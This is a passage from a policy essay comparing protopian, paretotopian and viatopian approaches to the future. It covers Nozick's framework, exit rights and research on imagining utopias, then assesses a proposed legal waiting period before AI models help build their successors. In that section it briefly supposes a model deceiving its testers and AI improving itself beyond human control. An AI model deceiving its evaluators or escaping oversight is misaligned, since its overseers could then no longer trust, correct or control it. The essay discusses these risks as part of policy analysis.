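Dai's other objection is that moral talk is partly a contest for status. People take up a moral view to win respect and would lose it by admitting that motive, so hardly anyone discusses the problem. Yet such contests can help a good cause. In 1787 the potter Josiah Wedgwood made a medallion showing an enslaved man in chains, and wearing it became fashionable. The abolitionist Thomas Clarkson was pleased that fashion had for once promoted justice. A worse cause could have become fashionable just as easily, and people who have won respect for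 an opinion are slow to give it up. A secret ballot after a public debate would let them change their minds without losing respect. It would suit ordinary citizens better than elected representatives, because voters need to know how their representatives voted.

### Moving to a better community

Robert Nozick thought that people with different ideals need not agree on which is best. In a thought experiment in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), you may imagine any community you like, but the people in it are free to leave and imagine one of their own. If you imagine a village where everyone waits on you, the others will soon leave. A community lasts only if nobody in it would rather leave for another that would also last.

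Nozick's framework, the "meta-utopia" that MacAskill mentions in his notes, lets people found their own communities. Nozick preferred filtering to designing. People try out many communities, abandon the ones that fail and improve the others, so no planner has to know in advance which is best. A minimal state enforces the rules. LibreTexts' *Anarchy State and Utopia (Robert Nozick)* lists the state's jobs as protection against force, theft and fraud, the enforcement of contracts, "and so on". The communities can be much stricter. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) gives as examples a kibbutz and a community built around one form of worship, and quotes Nozick's remark that there might turn out to be no capitalist institutions at all.

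The psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagined something similar in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He begins with the liberal rule that people may do as they like if they harm nobody. His Archipelago is a world of small nations, each with its own way of life, and people look for the one that suits their beliefs. Unifixion's *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* explains that a global institution called UniGov can override a nation, but its mandate is to protect everyone's right to leave.

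Both schemes treat people leaving a community as the sign that it has gone wrong. This sign can mislead, because people also leave good villages to find work and stay in bad ones to be near their parents. A government can also stop people from leaving. More than two and a half million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, and the government built the Berlin Wall in response. UniGov would have to be strong enough to make a nation take down such a wall.

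Somebody would then have to control UniGov. The American constitution of 1787 let each state decide whether to allow slavery, but it required free states to hand back people who had escaped from slave states. From 1850 federal officials enforced this, so the one authority above all the states used its power to stop people leaving.

MacAskill's "morally exploratory world", from his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), relies on debate as well as migration. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, he wants free speech, fairly free migration and perhaps charter cities, which have their own laws within a larger country. Public criticism could then reveal a bad result before people began to leave. Hanson's review quotes MacAskill as saying that having more children or a faster-growing economy doesn't make a society morally better. He therefore suggests international rules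 to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops a company from dominating a market.

He doesn't name anyone who could enforce such a rule. An enforcer would have to tell a country's people to have fewer children, turn away immigrants or split up. In Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), the philosopher Eric Schliesser complains more broadly that MacAskill takes no interest in the institutions that keep cultures diverse. In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), Schliesser distinguishes preserving many values from tolerating people who have no wish to explore. Nozick's framework has room for a village that is sure it already knows how to live, but it is less clear what a morally exploratory world would do with such a village.

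### People who cannot leave

Children can't choose their community, and the adults who could tell them about others may not want to. Nozick accepted that children must somehow learn what else the world offers, and recognized that their parents might object. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents in Wisconsin end their children's schooling at about 14. Justice William Douglas objected that the court should have asked the children what they wanted.

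Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children* argues against education laws because no single standard suits every community and the state might impose its own opinions. A narrower law could avoid most of these problems by requiring only that every child learn to read, learn that other communities exist, and know whom to ask for help in leaving. But a ten-year-old in a cruel community could hardly use that knowledge without help, so someone from outside would have to visit.

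Adults may not be able to afford to leave. A Hutterite colony, where all property is held in common, expelled some men for joining another church. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that they had no right to a share of what they had helped to build. Thousand Nations' *The framework is libertarian but any community within it need not be* (2009) is sympathetic to Nozick but says that people would have to find ways to make both leaving and entering cheaper. A fund that covered every leaver's fare and first year's rent would help, if the framework could tax communities to pay for it.

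Money doesn't help someone if no community will admit them. In July 1938, delegates from 32 countries met at Évian in France to discuss Jewish refugees from Germany and Austria, and nearly all the countries declined to take in many more. If communities are free to choose their members, few will compete for someone who needs constant care the way they will compete for doctors. A right to leave is worth little to that person unless some community has a duty to accept them.

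Leaving also doesn't protect people if another community engineers a deadly virus or builds a superintelligence it can't control, because either could endanger every other community. A Thousand Nations concedes that real communities affect one another and need somebody to settle their disputes. Unifixion's title suggests giving the central authority a narrow mandate. But even a narrow mandate can be intrusive. An authority whose only job was to prevent engineered viruses would have to inspect every laboratory in the world.

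### Leaving the choice to buyers

Simon, the reader who suggested markets as a route to viatopia, would have governments enforce the competition and tax rules, but admits it would be hard to write rules that still worked once superintelligence existed. Whoever produced a bad result would make a loss, which is often a quick and reliable sign that something has gone wrong.

A market is no use to people with nothing to spend. In the 1990s the maker of eflornithine, a drug for sleeping sickness, stopped producing it because patients in Africa couldn't pay. A few years later other companies sold the same substance in a cream that slowed women's facial hair growth. In 2001, after doctors campaigned, the manufacturer agreed to supply the drug to patients again. The market had worked as usual, supplying what people with money wanted, and it took people outside the market to notice what was wrong.

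An equal start would make the process fairer. In one of the interviews that MichaelA collected, MacAskill considered giving each of ten billion people an equal share of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies, and letting them trade. On the later count of 20 billion reachable galaxies, each person would get two. He thought this would probably turn out quite well, but worried that if there is a correct answer about what is valuable, many owners would miss it. Dividing the universe this way would also give everything to the people alive at the time, so anyone born later, and any digital mind, would depend on an owner's generosity.

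Simon also suggested preserving many kinds of society and arranging for those whose people fared best to grow. Growth would then be a better guide to welfare, but somebody would have to decide how to measure welfare, and every society would want a measure on which it did well.

### Who "we" are

Each of these processes needs a first step that nobody has the authority to take. The reader of Forethought's newsletter who complained about MacAskill's "we" thought that there is no group able to discuss the future together. The reader wrote that people would already have had such a discussion if they could, and that expecting a useful consensus is itself a form of utopianism.

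An institution can sometimes make possible a discussion that people have long avoided. In 2016 Ireland's parliament set up an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens, chaired by a judge. They heard evidence on abortion, which politicians had been reluctant to address, and recommended removing the near-total ban from the constitution. In 2018 about two-thirds of voters agreed. But Ireland already had a parliament to call the assembly and an electorate to approve its advice. The world has neither, so a global assembly would have to rely on governments to carry out its recommendations.

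Schliesser objects more sharply that MacAskill and his movement presume to act as a partial legislator for humanity, though neither the living nor the unborn have consented. He grants that MacAskill means well and proposes nothing illegal. Anyone who writes about politics makes proposals for other people, and these become legislation only when somebody imposes them, but Schliesser's worry is more pressing when the writers hope to persuade a few powerful companies instead of the public.

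Arel's *Viatopia and Buy-In* (2025) comes close to such a plan. Arel discusses how to win the support of AI companies, governments and the public, and counts the companies among the most likely allies. Most of their leaders signed a set of principles in 2017 on sharing the benefits of AI widely, and Arel hopes they will put public benefit first once they have built advanced AI that is safe. Arel admits that competition pushes them the other way. The public would also have little means of holding them to the promise once they had built such AI.

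### The companies' own visions

Another newsletter reader found it worrying that most visions of life after AGI come from the heads of AI companies. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, argues that such visions narrow the futures other people can propose. The study compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman of OpenAI and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Barkett uses critical discourse analysis, which means reading closely for what a text takes for granted, what it omits and how it supports its author's position. The study finds four moves in both essays:

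- **Disowning prophecy while prophesying.** Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts a doubled human lifespan.
- **Making AGI seem inevitable.** Altman writes of a "path" to the Intelligence Age, as if the destination had existed before anyone chose to build it.
- **Admitting risks without changing the forecast.** Altman concedes that the story won't be entirely positive, and at once calls the benefits tremendous.
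- **Making the company seem necessary.** Neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or investors, but each describes a future that people could hardly reach without firms like the author's.

According to Barkett, the essays don't mention slower development or development under other institutions, even to reject them. They describe the world's poor as people AI will help, but never as having a say in what gets built. Barkett wants public forums that present each stage of development as a choice and require companies to argue openly as businesses with their own interests.

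The evidence for so large a claim is thin. Barkett read two essays and acknowledges having no evidence of how their readers responded and no comparable company whose leader wrote differently. Barkett attributes the similarities partly to the position the two companies share, while accepting that imitation and market pressure may have contributed. A simpler explanation is that the two men had been colleagues for years, since Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Leaving an alternative out of an essay also doesn't prevent others from proposing it. MacAskill, for example, cited both men's visions when he published his own in January 2026. The study is more convincing about what the essays omit, and a planner could use its four moves to examine any vision of the future, including MacAskill's.

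### A checklist for any process

These questions help to show whether the people affected by a process have a real say in it and can remove whoever is in charge:

- Can they put forward an option that the organisers dislike, including the option of not going ahead?
- Does their decision bind anyone, or may those in charge thank them and ignore it?
- Who speaks for children, for people not yet born and for any digital minds that can suffer, and who chose that person?
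- Can someone with no money leave, and does anyone have a duty to take them in?
- Who outside the process looks for signs that it is going wrong, and can they publish what they find?
- Can a small group keep the process going for ever, or end it early?
- Who can dismiss the enforcers, and will the police, soldiers and AI systems obey the dismissal if the enforcers refuse to go?

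## Deciding whether to describe a destination after all

A process for choosing a future needs descriptions of possible futures. Cave argues that averting an apocalypse is not enough and that people also need visions of utopia. He wants them to learn from the turmoil of the twentieth century, and calls for a pragmatic utopianism of humility and hope. The humility distinguishes this from a blueprint, because planners who expect to be wrong about the ideal society have little justification for forcing it on people. Cave also asks how AGI could help establish the *conditions* for people to flourish. This is closer to MacAskill's waystation than to a finished design, because such conditions leave open what people will do with them. The main difference is that MacAskill warns against having any ultimate end state in mind, while Cave still wants people to have one, but tentatively.

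Readers may wonder whether an AI laboratory should publish visions of utopia. The DeepMind Institute presents its essays as conversation starters, not as Google's official view. Amodei (2024), who heads a rival company, had the same worry and admitted in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI companies can come across as propagandists when they talk about the benefits of AI.

### A mirror for the present

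One old argument for describing a utopia is that it shows people what is wrong with their own society. In *Utopia and the socialist imagination*, McManus (2026) reviews a book by David Albertson and Jason Blakely that makes this argument, with Thomas More as its model. More has a lawyer argue that only brutal punishment can keep order. The traveller Hythloday answers that England makes people into thieves and then punishes them for it. He says Utopia is safer than England, even though it treats thieves more leniently, because its people share their property and few of them are poor.

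A writer can be right about a present evil and badly wrong about what should replace it. More opposed hanging thieves, and England stopped hanging them in the 1830s, about three hundred years after he wrote, without building the society he described. This was fortunate, because his Utopians enslave people for serious crimes and can enslave a citizen for twice travelling without permission.

Fredric Jameson, the critic who imagined the universal army, thought utopias were useful in this limited way. The Nation's *Utopia and Dystopia Are Twins* explains that he treated them as diagnostic tools, so two utopias that contradict each other can both be useful. Suppose half the young people in a city have no work and the other half work nights. A utopia in which everybody has a good job and another in which nobody needs one would both show that something is wrong. This avoids Popper's objection,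 because nobody has to agree on a final state. But the city's government still has to decide whether to create jobs or pay people an income without them, and the two utopias support opposite choices.

### Kelly's labour of imagination

Kelly rejects utopia but still wants people to imagine good futures. In his 2026 essay, he calls arriving at protopia "primarily a labor of imagination". There are millions of ways to break something and only a few ways to get it right, so disasters come to mind more easily. They also make better stories, and he thinks a century of films has trained people to expect the future to be a mess. He believes people who can picture the few hard ways for things to go right are more likely to move toward them.

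This seems at odds with his recommendation, in the same essay, to start with harms that people have already measured. The two are compatible if people use imagination to come up with the remedies. For example, somebody had to think of painting a line on a ship's hull before Parliament could require one.

The research group Metagov runs the Protopian Prize, a 2026 fiction contest meant to get more of these futures written down. Kelly is one of the judges. Entrants write about people who work towards a freer future, meet obstacles and bring about real change. The future should be "workably better than today", neither flawless nor catastrophic. Stories about public AI and stories about democratic futures have separate prizes. For a planner, the obstacles are the most valuable part of the brief, because utopian writers have usually skipped the politics of how to reach the societies they describe.

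Slight improvement is hard to write about, though, because a story set next year would have little to show. A writer who jumps fifty years ahead has more to describe but, like a utopian, is then describing a distant society the writer thinks is good. The only difference a reader would notice may be that the protopian's characters still have serious problems.

### What imagining a utopia does to people

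Kelly gives no evidence that picturing a good future makes people work for it. There was some reason to expect the opposite, because the psychologist Gabriele Oettingen and others had found that people who merely fantasise about personal success tend to try less hard. In *Functions of Utopia*, Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when people imagine a good society instead.

In one of their experiments, 201 Americans recruited online answered questions about their society. Some of them had first written about the best society they could hope for, while a control group went straight to the questions. These were the average scores:

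| | Control group | After imagining a utopia | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Willingness to act for change** | 4.34 | 4.76 | 0.34 |
| **Satisfaction with society** | 3.18 | 2.61 | −0.45 |
| **Belief that society is fair** | 3.75 | 3.15 | −0.50 |
| **Appeal of escapist daydreams** | 4.24 | 4.34 | 0.09 |

The effect size is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. An effect size of 0.34 means that if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had imagined a utopia would be more willing to act about 60 per cent of the time. The difference in escapism was small enough to be due to chance, so there was no sign that imagining a utopia made people more escapist.

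Another experiment, with 197 people, produced similar effects and tested the order of the tasks. People who described a utopia and then their own society became more critical and more willing to act. People who described their own society first were no different from those who hadn't thought about utopia at all. A speaker who wants action might therefore do better to begin with the destination. But each group had only about 40 people, and describing a utopia alone worked as well as describing both.

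When Fernando and colleagues combined all their results, the effect on willingness to act rose to 0.66. A planner shouldn't rely on that figure, because it includes a survey of 341 people in the United States and Britain. The survey found that people who like thinking about ideal societies are also more willing to act, but caring more about politics may explain both.

Even the experiments measured only what people said they would like to do, a few minutes after the writing task. The participants were also bound to like their utopias because they had invented them, whereas planners usually have to win people over with a utopia that someone else invented.

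### A green city and a city of robots

In *Greens or Space Invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues gave people a ready-made future. One group imagined a city with clean energy, plenty of wildlife and "just enough to share so that nobody lives in poverty". Another imagined a rich city where machines fulfil almost every need and desire. A control group described an ordinary day.

In the first study, with 124 people, neither city made its group more willing, on average, to work for social change, though the study was too small to detect a modest effect. Among those who imagined the green city, the people who liked it more were also more willing to act and more likely to give part of a $1 bonus to the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation. There was no such link for the robot city. But an environmentalist would probably have liked the green city and given to the Sierra Club anyway, so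 the donations don't show that imagining the city changed anyone's mind.

The second study, with 288 people, is better evidence because the groups themselves differed. People who had imagined the green city were more likely than either of the other groups to say they would do things like sign an environmental petition. This measure favoured the green city, but the researchers also asked how much people strove to improve the economy, where the robot city might have had the advantage, and found no difference.

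They think this is because people believed they could help. Those who imagined the green city were more inclined to agree that ordinary people could bring it about. People tend to expect technology to advance whatever they do, and few have the skills to develop it themselves. If that is right, voters may like the abundance that Drexler and the AI companies describe but wait for it to arrive. A planner who wants their help would have to explain what a nurse or a town councillor could do.

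Fernando and colleagues present the two cities as a test of a moderate ideal against a maximal one. In earlier research across several countries, people's ideal levels of things like health, freedom and technology clustered around 70 to 80 per cent of the maximum, so the team had reason to expect the moderate city to appeal. But a city without pollution or poverty is far more than slightly better than today, and the two cities differ in subject as well as in ambition. To test Kelly's idea, researchers would have to compare a city that has abolished poverty with the same city after it has cut poverty by a few per cent, which neither paper does.

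### Whether a good picture makes people hurry

If pictures of the future do make people act, they could also make them act too soon. Tristan Katz raised this concern in a comment on MacAskill's essay for Forethought. MacAskill had compared the coming change to the evolution of life. Katz replied that fitting such a change into a few years must involve immense risks, so the priority should be to delay it until people can make it safe. Katz wanted any positive vision to carry an explicit disclaimer that this is a future "we should be actively trying to avoid", and compared leaving it out to describing a good nuclear future, just before anyone had built a bomb, without mentioning that the best course was to wait.

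Something close to this happened after the invention of the atomic bomb. In December 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations how atomic energy could serve farming, medicine and electricity supply. In pursuing this vision, the United States and its allies helped other countries to build reactors, which also helped to spread the danger of nuclear weapons. India used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes in the nuclear device it tested in 1974. But Eisenhower's speech also proposed what became the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspections are one of the main safeguards against countries diverting nuclear material to weapons.

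Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes a sharper version of Katz's complaint. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create one.

A magnificent picture of the future doesn't have to make people hurry. Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 30 per cent risk of losing everything, and waiting twenty years would cut the risk to 10 per cent. Someone who pictures a happy civilisation lasting billions of years should want to wait, because the delay is trivial by comparison and raises the chance of getting that civilisation from 70 to 90 per cent. But someone who hopes to see it before dying may prefer to rush. Hendrycks's warning has more force when the imagined future could be achieved without people. If blissful AIs provide nearly all its value, a believer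 may regard human extinction as a small part of what could go wrong, and care less about preventing it.

Jonas Hallgren replied to Katz in the same discussion that the argument for keeping quiet about good outcomes is much weaker if nobody can stop or slow superintelligence. Hallgren added that even if people can slow it, they respond better to a specific thing to do than to a "don't", because picturing something better helps them see which actions to take.

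The experiments don't settle this, since none compared a goal with a prohibition. *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics* suggests that a frightening future can guide people too, because they try to avoid it. Prohibitions sometimes work. In Montreal in 1987, governments agreed to cut production of chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and later agreed to phase them out. But manufacturers were already developing substitutes, so companies that gave up one product had another to sell.

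The Montreal agreement suggests that Katz could benefit from Hallgren's advice. People who want a delay could describe how everyone would use the extra years, such as by training inspectors and using existing AI to look for cures. Katz's disclaimer also goes too far, because a good society after the transition could still be worth having even though a reckless transition should be avoided. It would be more accurate to attach a list of what has to be working before the transition begins.

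### Pictures that people can give up

Describing an end state is most useful when separate people have to build things that fit together. Britain's early railway companies improved their own lines without agreeing on how far apart the rails should be. Where the Great Western's broad track met the narrower track most others used, porters had to move goods from one train to another. The Great Western didn't finish converting its lines until 1892. If the companies had shared even a rough picture of a national network in the 1830s, they could have avoided decades of trouble.

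A description of the destination also helps when things will get worse before they get better. While a tram network is being built, for example, people who have never seen the plan will see only dug-up roads. A description adds much less when the next step is obvious without it, as it was with overloaded ships. It is most dangerous when the person relying on it can make permanent changes.

The simplest way to mark a picture of the future as provisional is to say so. Amodei calls his vision guesswork and hopes it will be useful even if most of the details turn out to be wrong. This is honest, but readers who remember the cures he describes can easily forget that caveat.

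South Africans used a sturdier method during the negotiations that ended apartheid. In 1991 and 1992, 22 people from politics, business and the unions met at the Mont Fleur conference centre and wrote four stories about the country's next ten years. In "Ostrich", the white government refuses a real settlement. In "Lame Duck", the transition drags on under a government too constrained to act. In "Icarus", a popular new government spends more than the country can afford and the economy crashes. The hopeful story was called "Flight of the Flamingos" because flamingos take off slowly and fly together. Nobody could mistake the four stories for a blueprint because they were incompatible, and each failure had a cause that people could watch for. The government elected in 1994 did borrow cautiously, though it had many reasons to do so besides the warning in "Icarus".

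A council that hopes for a town without cars could do something similar. It could publish a description of that town alongside one in which a few shared, self-driving cars use the same streets, and let both descriptions lapse after five years unless councillors vote to renew them. It could state in advance what would count against each, such as shops closing or ambulances arriving late. Meanwhile, it could close one street with movable planters, without demolishing anyone's garage.

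Planners for superintelligence will have fewer steps that are as easy to undo as moving a planter. They can still describe the society they hope for, but they should be able to defend each permanent step even if that description turns out to be wrong. A reliable way to check what other countries' data centres are doing would pass this test, because planners could defend it whether or not people end up wanting Drexler's starships.

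## Judging one proposal by all three framings

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a law that would make AI companies wait before letting a powerful model build its own successor, a step they may be unable to undo. Protopians, paretotopians and viatopians would each have reasons to support the wait, but they would ask different questions about it and attach different conditions.

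### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Companies already use AI to improve AI, for example by having models write code that filters training data. In the extreme case, a model might build its successor, which would build the next, while nobody intervened or understood what was happening. Amodei calls this full recursive self-improvement. He thinks AI may soon be capable of it and that any company would be wrong to allow it.

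*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the main passage of the proposal. Under the proposal, after a company trains a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities than before, it must wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

The wait is one of five principles for legislation that Amodei (2026) sets out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The other four are:

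- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent experts would work inside each company with roughly the access that employees have.
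- **Pacing.** An agency could stop a model that reached certain capabilities without matching gains in safety and security.

Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) adds that the plan's rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Anthropic has begun its own shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable, though safety and security staff may use it immediately. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 and 60 days to pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei still opposes a general pause because he considers it infeasible and undesirable.

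### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The term describes an industry bending regulation to its own advantage. In 1892, for example, the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to press to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little.

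Sacks argues that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. A $5 million audit would take 0.01% of revenue at a company that brings in $50 billion, but half of it at a start-up that brings in $10 million. He adds that the rules might suit a company with a single family of models, but not the many firms that make small custom ones.

This is a good argument against auditing start-ups, but the plan doesn't propose that. It has less force against the wait, which takes time instead of money and most affects companies with the strongest new models, including Anthropic. But somebody will have to decide which companies count as near the frontier, and large companies will lobby over that decision. VandeHei and Allen also point out that small models can be dangerous, especially when people can download them and remove the safeguards, so exempting small firms is risky too.

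Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, that Sacks wanted product liability instead of an approval system to discipline AI companies. Amodei wants both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei because liability alone gives companies too little incentive to prevent catastrophes. Nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone, and a company worth $1 trillion that caused $20 trillion of damage could pay for at most a twentieth of it.

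The suspicion that Anthropic is acting in its own interest is harder to dispel. After Amodei's first essay on the subject, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A company in the lead may welcome a rule that slows everyone, which doesn't make the rule bad but is a reason for others to write the details. Amodei now asks Congress to write them. OpenAI's leaders published their own essay on the same day, calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but Parekh found no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement in it.

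### How much time the wait would buy

Judging the plan requires knowing how long it would delay the most dangerous systems. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) made a quick estimate for Anthropic's 14-day version in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumed six more generations of models before the company lost control, with no progress during the waits, and got 6 × 14 = 84 days. The same calculation for a 60-day wait gives 360 days.

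But researchers would carry on working with the best model that had already finished its wait, which would be only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, allowed for this and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with a wide spread, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Gould and Bostock's estimate agrees with Lifland's, but they used a model built by Lifland's own organisation, the AI Futures Project, so the agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Both estimates are well below the "extra year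 or two" that Amodei had hoped for in September.

### What a protopian would measure

The wait suits a protopian because it restricts one use of one kind of model for a few months. It also begins whenever a much stronger model appears, so the review keeps pace with the technology, which a review every two years can't do.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out how such a rule could run:

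1. The company sends an auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and this starts the clock.
2. Until the minimum period ends, the company may use that version only for safety testing. This is stricter than Amodei's rule, which bars only research on capabilities.
3. In an emergency, the auditor may release one named version early, for instance to counter a harmful model that is already doing damage. The body that sets the rules then confirms or revokes the decision.
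4. The minimum starts at 10 days and may rise to 90 as models develop problems that take longer to find.

The rule compares each new version with the last model that completed a wait, so a company can't avoid it by making twenty small upgrades, each too minor to count.

A protopian would then record the day testers found each serious fault. If they found 40 faults in ten models in the first two weeks, 12 in the next six weeks and one in the month after that, a wait of about two months would look sensible. But some faults appear only when many copies of a model work together or when one works for a long time, so finding few faults in the third month might mean that the tests were too short. Totals can also mislead. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues while it was delaying its next model, according to the Straits Times, but we can't tell from that number alone how many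 of them a thief could have used.

The harm that matters most hasn't happened, so nobody can measure how much less likely the wait makes it. That affects whether a trial should start with a short wait or a long one. Reformers usually begin with a small change and enlarge it if it works, as annawang does by starting at 10 days. But if a wait that is too long only wastes money and time, while one that is too short might let something escape for good, a careful protopian would instead start at 60 or 90 days and shorten the wait as the tests improved. The law should also expire after a few years unless Congress renews it, and companies should have to publish what the testers found and when.

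### Who would accept the wait, and on what terms

A paretotopian would begin with the companies. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei's remark that six weeks is "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited alone could fall behind. If all of them waited, each would lose roughly the same time and their ranking might hardly change. But a company that relies unusually heavily on its own AI for research would lose more than the others and might ask for something in return.

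Häggström thinks this reasoning excuses too much. He holds that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. This is a sound moral principle if the company really is on that course. A paretotopian asks what companies would actually agree to, and Anthropic's answer so far is 14 days on its own, or 60 or more if other companies take part.

Other countries would want different terms. Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. A delay of about four months would use up a third to two-thirds of that lead, so China's leaders might welcome an American delay without wanting to delay themselves. Amodei would also keep tight limits on chip sales to China, which makes his proposal worse for China than the delay alone. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer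 than the American lead, and therefore wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal. A paretotopian would have to find out what China would want in exchange, and whether inspectors could check that both sides were keeping to the deal.

The proposed law would also affect people waiting for cures. In September, Amodei (2026) recalled in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. His law would restrict only research on making AI more capable, so hospitals and laboratories could use any model available to them, including one still in its waiting period. But it would delay later models, and patients would lose the discoveries those models might have made sooner.

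If advanced AI would save five million lives a year, delaying it by 126 days would mean about 1.7 million more deaths. The delay would save as many people in expectation if it cut the chance of a catastrophe killing all eight billion people by one in 4,600. That is a small reduction, so someone who compares totals could easily accept the delay. But a Pareto improvement must leave nobody worse off, and nobody can compensate a woman who dies in March because a cure was delayed until June. She might well have preferred the safer world before she fell ill, and might reasonably object once she knew her diagnosis.

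Her loss doesn't show up when Drexler compares outcomes with the present, as he usually does, because the survivors of a successful transition would be far richer than people are today whether or not companies had waited. A paretotopian should therefore ask for a wait that covers every frontier company, discussions with China about a matching wait, and early access for medical researchers to each new model while the model is barred from use in AI research. Early access would be a small burden on the companies, though the model would still need safeguards against misuse.

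### Whether it improves the odds of a near-best future

A viatopian would care less about the number of days than about what people did with them. If testers discovered on day 59 that a model was deceiving them and the company could still put it to work on day 61, the wait would have achieved little, so the agency's powers to extend the wait and to block a training run matter more to a viatopian than the initial 60 days.

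The wait could also be judged by whether it would improve the futures in which humanity survives. MacAskill's illustrative figures are an 80 per cent chance of survival and a future a tenth as good as the best, which give an expected value of 0.08. If the wait raised the chance of survival to 81 per cent, the expected value would rise to 0.081. If it instead raised the value of the surviving futures from 0.10 to 0.11, the expected value would rise to 0.088, a gain eight times as large. Independent evaluators and practice at slowing down might improve those futures, because later governments could use them for other decisions. Lifland also sees some value in Anthropic's 14 days as practice.

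The same powers could do harm. A president who wanted the only powerful AI could use the agency to stop any company's training run. Suppose the plan raises the expected value to 0.088 before counting the chance that it leads to a permanent ruler, whose future would be worth nothing. If that chance is above about 9 per cent, the expected value is lower with the plan than without it. These numbers are invented, and nobody could estimate the real ones precisely, but the example suggests three conditions: courts should be able to overturn the agency's decisions, the rules should bind government projects as well as private ones, and the evaluators should answer to more than one body.

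With those conditions, a viatopian would support the wait and probably ask for a longer one.

### When protopians and viatopians part company

Simon, a Forethought commenter, asked MacAskill for examples where protopians and viatopians would recommend different actions. On this proposal, they would agree to begin the wait but could disagree about when to end it.

Suppose that after three years twelve models have waited 60 days each. Testers have found nothing serious, and the companies can show what the delays cost. A protopian who judges by results would shorten the wait or abolish it. A viatopian would ask how much testers can infer from those twelve models about the thirteenth, which may be far more capable. Even if each model had a one in ten chance of a dangerous fault, there would be a 28 per cent chance that none of the twelve had one. The record therefore isn't very reassuring, and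 the harm from a single failure might be permanent.

A protopian can close much of this gap by counting forecasts of permanent harm as evidence. A viatopian, though, could wait forever without anyone having shown that the wait does any good. Someone can always say that the next model might be the dangerous one, and no number of clean tests will refute that. A viatopian should therefore say beforehand what would justify a shorter wait, such as tests that reliably catch faults engineers have deliberately planted in a model.

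### The six questions put to each framing

The wait also makes the framings easier to compare on the six tests drawn from Popper, Berlin and Hayek.

| Question | Protopia | Paretotopia | Viatopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed end:** does it need an agreed final state? | No, because people only have to agree that one change was an improvement, though they may quarrel over how to measure it. | No, because any future that nearly everyone strongly prefers to the present will do. | It needs no final state, but people must agree on what a good intermediate one requires. |
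| **Correction:** can people see errors, trace them and undo them? | They usually can when steps are small and harms appear quickly, but not when the first failure is permanent. | They can while the parties remain roughly equal, but a party that pulls ahead may refuse to reopen the bargain. | They can if the institutions stay open to amendment, though the stability that MacAskill wants could protect a mistake. |
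| **Value conflict:** does it leave room for goods that exclude one another? | It does if people keep several measures of progress, because a single average hides which good lost. | It does when abundance lets each side have what it wants, but two sides can't both have the final say. | It does while many futures stay open, but wealth and technology help some ways of life more than others. |
| **Knowledge:** does it need what no planner can know? | It needs little, because people learn by trying, except when a trial might kill them. | It needs a lot, because negotiators must learn what each side really wants and each side has reasons to bluff. | Calculating a society's expected value needs far too much, but comparing two policies can need much less. |
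| **Sacrifice:** who bears losses now for gains later? | The losers may be people whom the average leaves out, such as sailors who drown while freight gets cheaper. | The losers should be few, but a patient who dies before the abundance arrives is still one of them. | People alive now may give up benefits for a future they won't see, and no rule limits how much. |
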